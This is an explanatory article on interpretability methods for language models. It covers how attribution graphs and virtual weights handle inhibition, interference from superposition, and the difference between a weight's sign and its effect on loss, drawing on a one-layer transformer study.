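Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features about basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Suppressing these features made "basketball" much less likely, as expected from the graph. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence about the size of effects but not their direction, because both quantities were absolute values.

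*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features just reproduce the model's own hidden units, and builds attribution graphs directly from those units. This avoids the transcoder's errors. But gated hidden units, unlike transcoder features, can have negative activations, so in a model that uses them an edge may not have the same sign as its weight.

### Suppressed features

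An attribution graph contains only active features, so it omits any feature that others have suppressed to zero. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method. In their example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing what kept these features off.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of +2 from any question, and a feature for familiar names has a weight of −1 to it:

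| Name in the question | Activation of the name feature | Pre-activation of "can't answer" | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Only the name feature |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 2 | Only "can't answer" |

The inhibitory edge appears in neither graph because the two features are never active together. A graph can show inhibition only if the inhibited feature remains active, though weakened.

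Ameisen and colleagues found the link by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", looking at every feature active in at least one of them. Inactive features can be added to a graph by hand, but that requires guessing which of many millions matter. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. This search would miss a feature with two inhibitors if either one is enough to suppress it.

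Some researchers leave out inhibition. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how image models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They start from the concept's score and trace back through positive edges only. Each node divides its credit among its positive inputs in proportion to their size.

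If a feature has incoming edges of +5, +3 and −6, its pre-activation is 2, and the two positive inputs get 5/8 and 3/8 of the credit. Without the −6, the pre-activation would be 8 and the credit would be the same. The method therefore can't distinguish a feature whose positive inputs are mostly cancelled from one that has no negative inputs. It also omits any path with two negative edges, even though such a path supports the score.

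Ding and colleagues tested the circuits by adding noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. When those features carried half of the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold at one of the higher noise levels. This shows that the features they kept are important, but it doesn't test whether the negative edges they dropped also matter.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) remove an edge only if its absolute value is small, so strong negative edges stay. In one case, a model counts five fingers on a hand with six. They found that features for hands strongly excite those for "five", while visual features for the digit 6 are suppressed to about the level of other numbers. A graph with only positive edges would omit the suppression.

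### Weights for every prompt at once

The direct part of a virtual weight doesn't depend on the prompt, so in principle we could read a feature's connections once and know them for all text. But interference from superposition gives almost every pair of features some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the very largest positive weights in an 18-layer model connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

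They tried to filter out such weights by multiplying each one by a measure of how often its two features are active together. For a source $i$ and a target $j$ with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the simplest version is

$$V_{ij} \times \text{average of } a_i \text{, counted as zero whenever } a_j = 0.$$

A second version counts cases where the target is strongly active more heavily, and it made the list of connections for a feature that predicts names of games much easier to understand. But both versions can score strong inhibition too low. Suppose the name feature from the table has activation 3 on half of all questions. With a weight of −1, it always switches the "can't answer" feature off, so the simplest version gives the connection a score of 0. With a weight of −0.5, it leaves that feature slightly active, at 0.5, and the score is −0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75, which is larger in magnitude even though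 the inhibition is weaker. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filters of this kind miss important inhibitory weights.

WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, checks the weights in another way. It describes a feature in three steps:

1. It finds the tokens with unusually large weights to the feature, and the tokens that the feature itself promotes.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually large weights to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them to the list.
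3. It runs the model on each candidate input token by itself and keeps those that activate the feature.

The last step removes much of the interference, and the method doesn't require a second language model to write the description. The method produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the other features depend on context. For instance, one feature responds to plotting code and has a strong link from a feature for "plots", but the word "plots" alone doesn't activate it.

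The third step can only confirm excitation. A token that inhibits the feature leaves it at zero, and so does an unrelated token.

### A small transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transformer small enough to measure interference weights directly. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU units and about 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on English text and code. The model has no normalisation, so every direct route is a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and calculated the virtual weights between all the parts.

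The model has 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs:

| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to next-token scores | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to next-token scores, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
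| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. Training couldn't set them independently, because they all pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, in whatever direction. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the score of token $j$, it is

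$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 \times \text{average of } s^2\,p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is always very improbable when its source is active. Since $w$ is squared, effectiveness has no sign.

A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases the model's loss on average. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

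### Two signs

We therefore need to distinguish the sign of a weight, which shows whether it raises or lowers its target, from the sign of its helpfulness, which indicates whether that change improves the model's predictions.

For weights to next-token scores, a weight's effect on the score is easy to relate to its effect on the loss. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a token, which then has a probability of 10%. Without the weight, the probability would be 3.9%. If that token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by $\ln(0.1/0.039)$, or about 0.93 nats. If another token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats, because the other tokens share the freed probability.

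So a positive weight helps when its target token comes next and hurts when any other token does, while a negative weight does the reverse. In this example, the weight helps on average if the target follows in more than about 6.5% of such cases. It always raises the target's score, but its effect on the loss depends on which token comes next, so only the average effect on the loss has a definite sign. Turner and colleagues needed a great deal of text to determine that average because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

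The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any possible next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because this weight is positive, it raises the score of "utions" every time "IN" appears, which can only make the predictions worse.

This holds even though adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, because "utions" has the largest weight, so this route raises its score relative to every other token's.

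The harm is small because other routes keep "utions" improbable. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting those weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which is more common after "IN". The rest of the top few are also plausible endings in capitals.

Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. One feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are quite helpful. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as "European". A feature for the ends of French and other European words is harder to interpret. Its largest weights are to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

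### A feature for new lines

Another feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mainly in blocks of code that declare one item after another. It is weakly active on some other whitespace tokens. Its weight from the newline token is only weakly positive, although one would expect it to be large. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens.

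The position weights are misleading because each position also affects the feature through attention, which almost cancels the direct effect. The net effect is at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to fire.

The useful signal comes through attention from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. But this signal is about equally strong at newlines and at other whitespace. The negative weights separate the two by raising the amount of attention input that the feature needs at whitespace tokens. With invented numbers, let the feature fire when its total input exceeds 2, and let attention supply 3:

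| Current token | Direct weight | Attention input needed | Total input | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | +0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Active |
| Other whitespace | −3 | 5 | 0 | Off |

The direct weights from whitespace and newline tokens are the most effective and the most helpful. The whitespace weights are negative, but they improve the model's predictions. If we ranked the direct weights by size and read only the positive ones, we would miss these negative weights and might conclude that the feature detects positions. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive and makes the predictions worse.

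Turner and colleagues could detect this inhibition because they scored the weights into a feature by removing them. In the table, removing the −3 raises the total input at whitespace from 0 to 3, which turns the feature on, so the weight's score reflects its role in keeping the feature off. A score that counts a weight only while its target is active, like the filter Ameisen and colleagues used, would be zero here.

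### How many weights matter

The model's loss was about 3.4 nats before any virtual weights were removed. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

Removing the smallest weights did far more damage than choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness, both overall and within every group except the negative weights from features to next-token scores.

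The effectiveness of negative weights adds up to 1.59, compared with 3.62 for positive weights, so keeping only positive weights would lose about 30% of the total. Ding and colleagues studied different models, but this result suggests that positive edges alone can leave out a good deal.

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the weights, and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% that were harmful on average. For many of these weights, the average was too close to zero to be sure of its sign.

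Despite the near-even split, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by about 13 times as much in total as the harmful ones raised it. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and within each group the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training creates strong pressure to correct a harmful weight that often changes the output, but little pressure to correct one like "IN" to "utions".

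Even after pruning, there are too many weights to read. Keeping 15% of them leaves about 50 million, while the original model had 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1% leaves roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, but the model then performs much worse. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, though finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. They doubt that a better score would make the model much sparser and think a better set of features is more promising. Gao and colleagues instead train weight-sparse transformers, removing most weights during training.

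### Global signs and signs on one prompt

The positive sign of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is correct, but it does not show that the model has learned to write "utions" after "IN". A global sign gives the direction of a direct effect, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter or helps the model.

An attribution graph for one prompt avoids part of this problem because it includes only features that are active on that prompt, and pruning removes edges with little influence on the answer. Researchers originally turned to such graphs to avoid interference. However, the signs of the edges hold only for that prompt, and the graph omits features that were completely inhibited, along with the edges that inhibited them.

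A graph for a single prompt can still include interference. On a prompt ending in "IN", the edge to "utions" is real and positive, and it would appear if someone traced that token's score. The graph cannot show that the edge is harmful on average, because that depends on which tokens follow "IN" in other texts.

Three checks are useful before interpreting the sign of a global weight. The first is whether the source is ever active when the target is active or could be. A negative weight can keep the target off, so this check requires removing the weight and seeing whether the target turns on. The second is whether another route from the same source cancels the direct one, as attention did for the position weights. The third is whether the weight changes the model's output.

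These checks are feasible for every weight in a one-layer model, but helpfulness takes a lot of computation even there, and Turner and colleagues say that neither score scales well to the largest models. Studying a narrow task takes less computation. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition problems with numbers below 100 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights then made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 has positive weights to features for sums ending in 5. Restricting the task reduces interference without requiring any two features to be active together, so it can keep an inhibitory link that a filter based on joint activity would discard.
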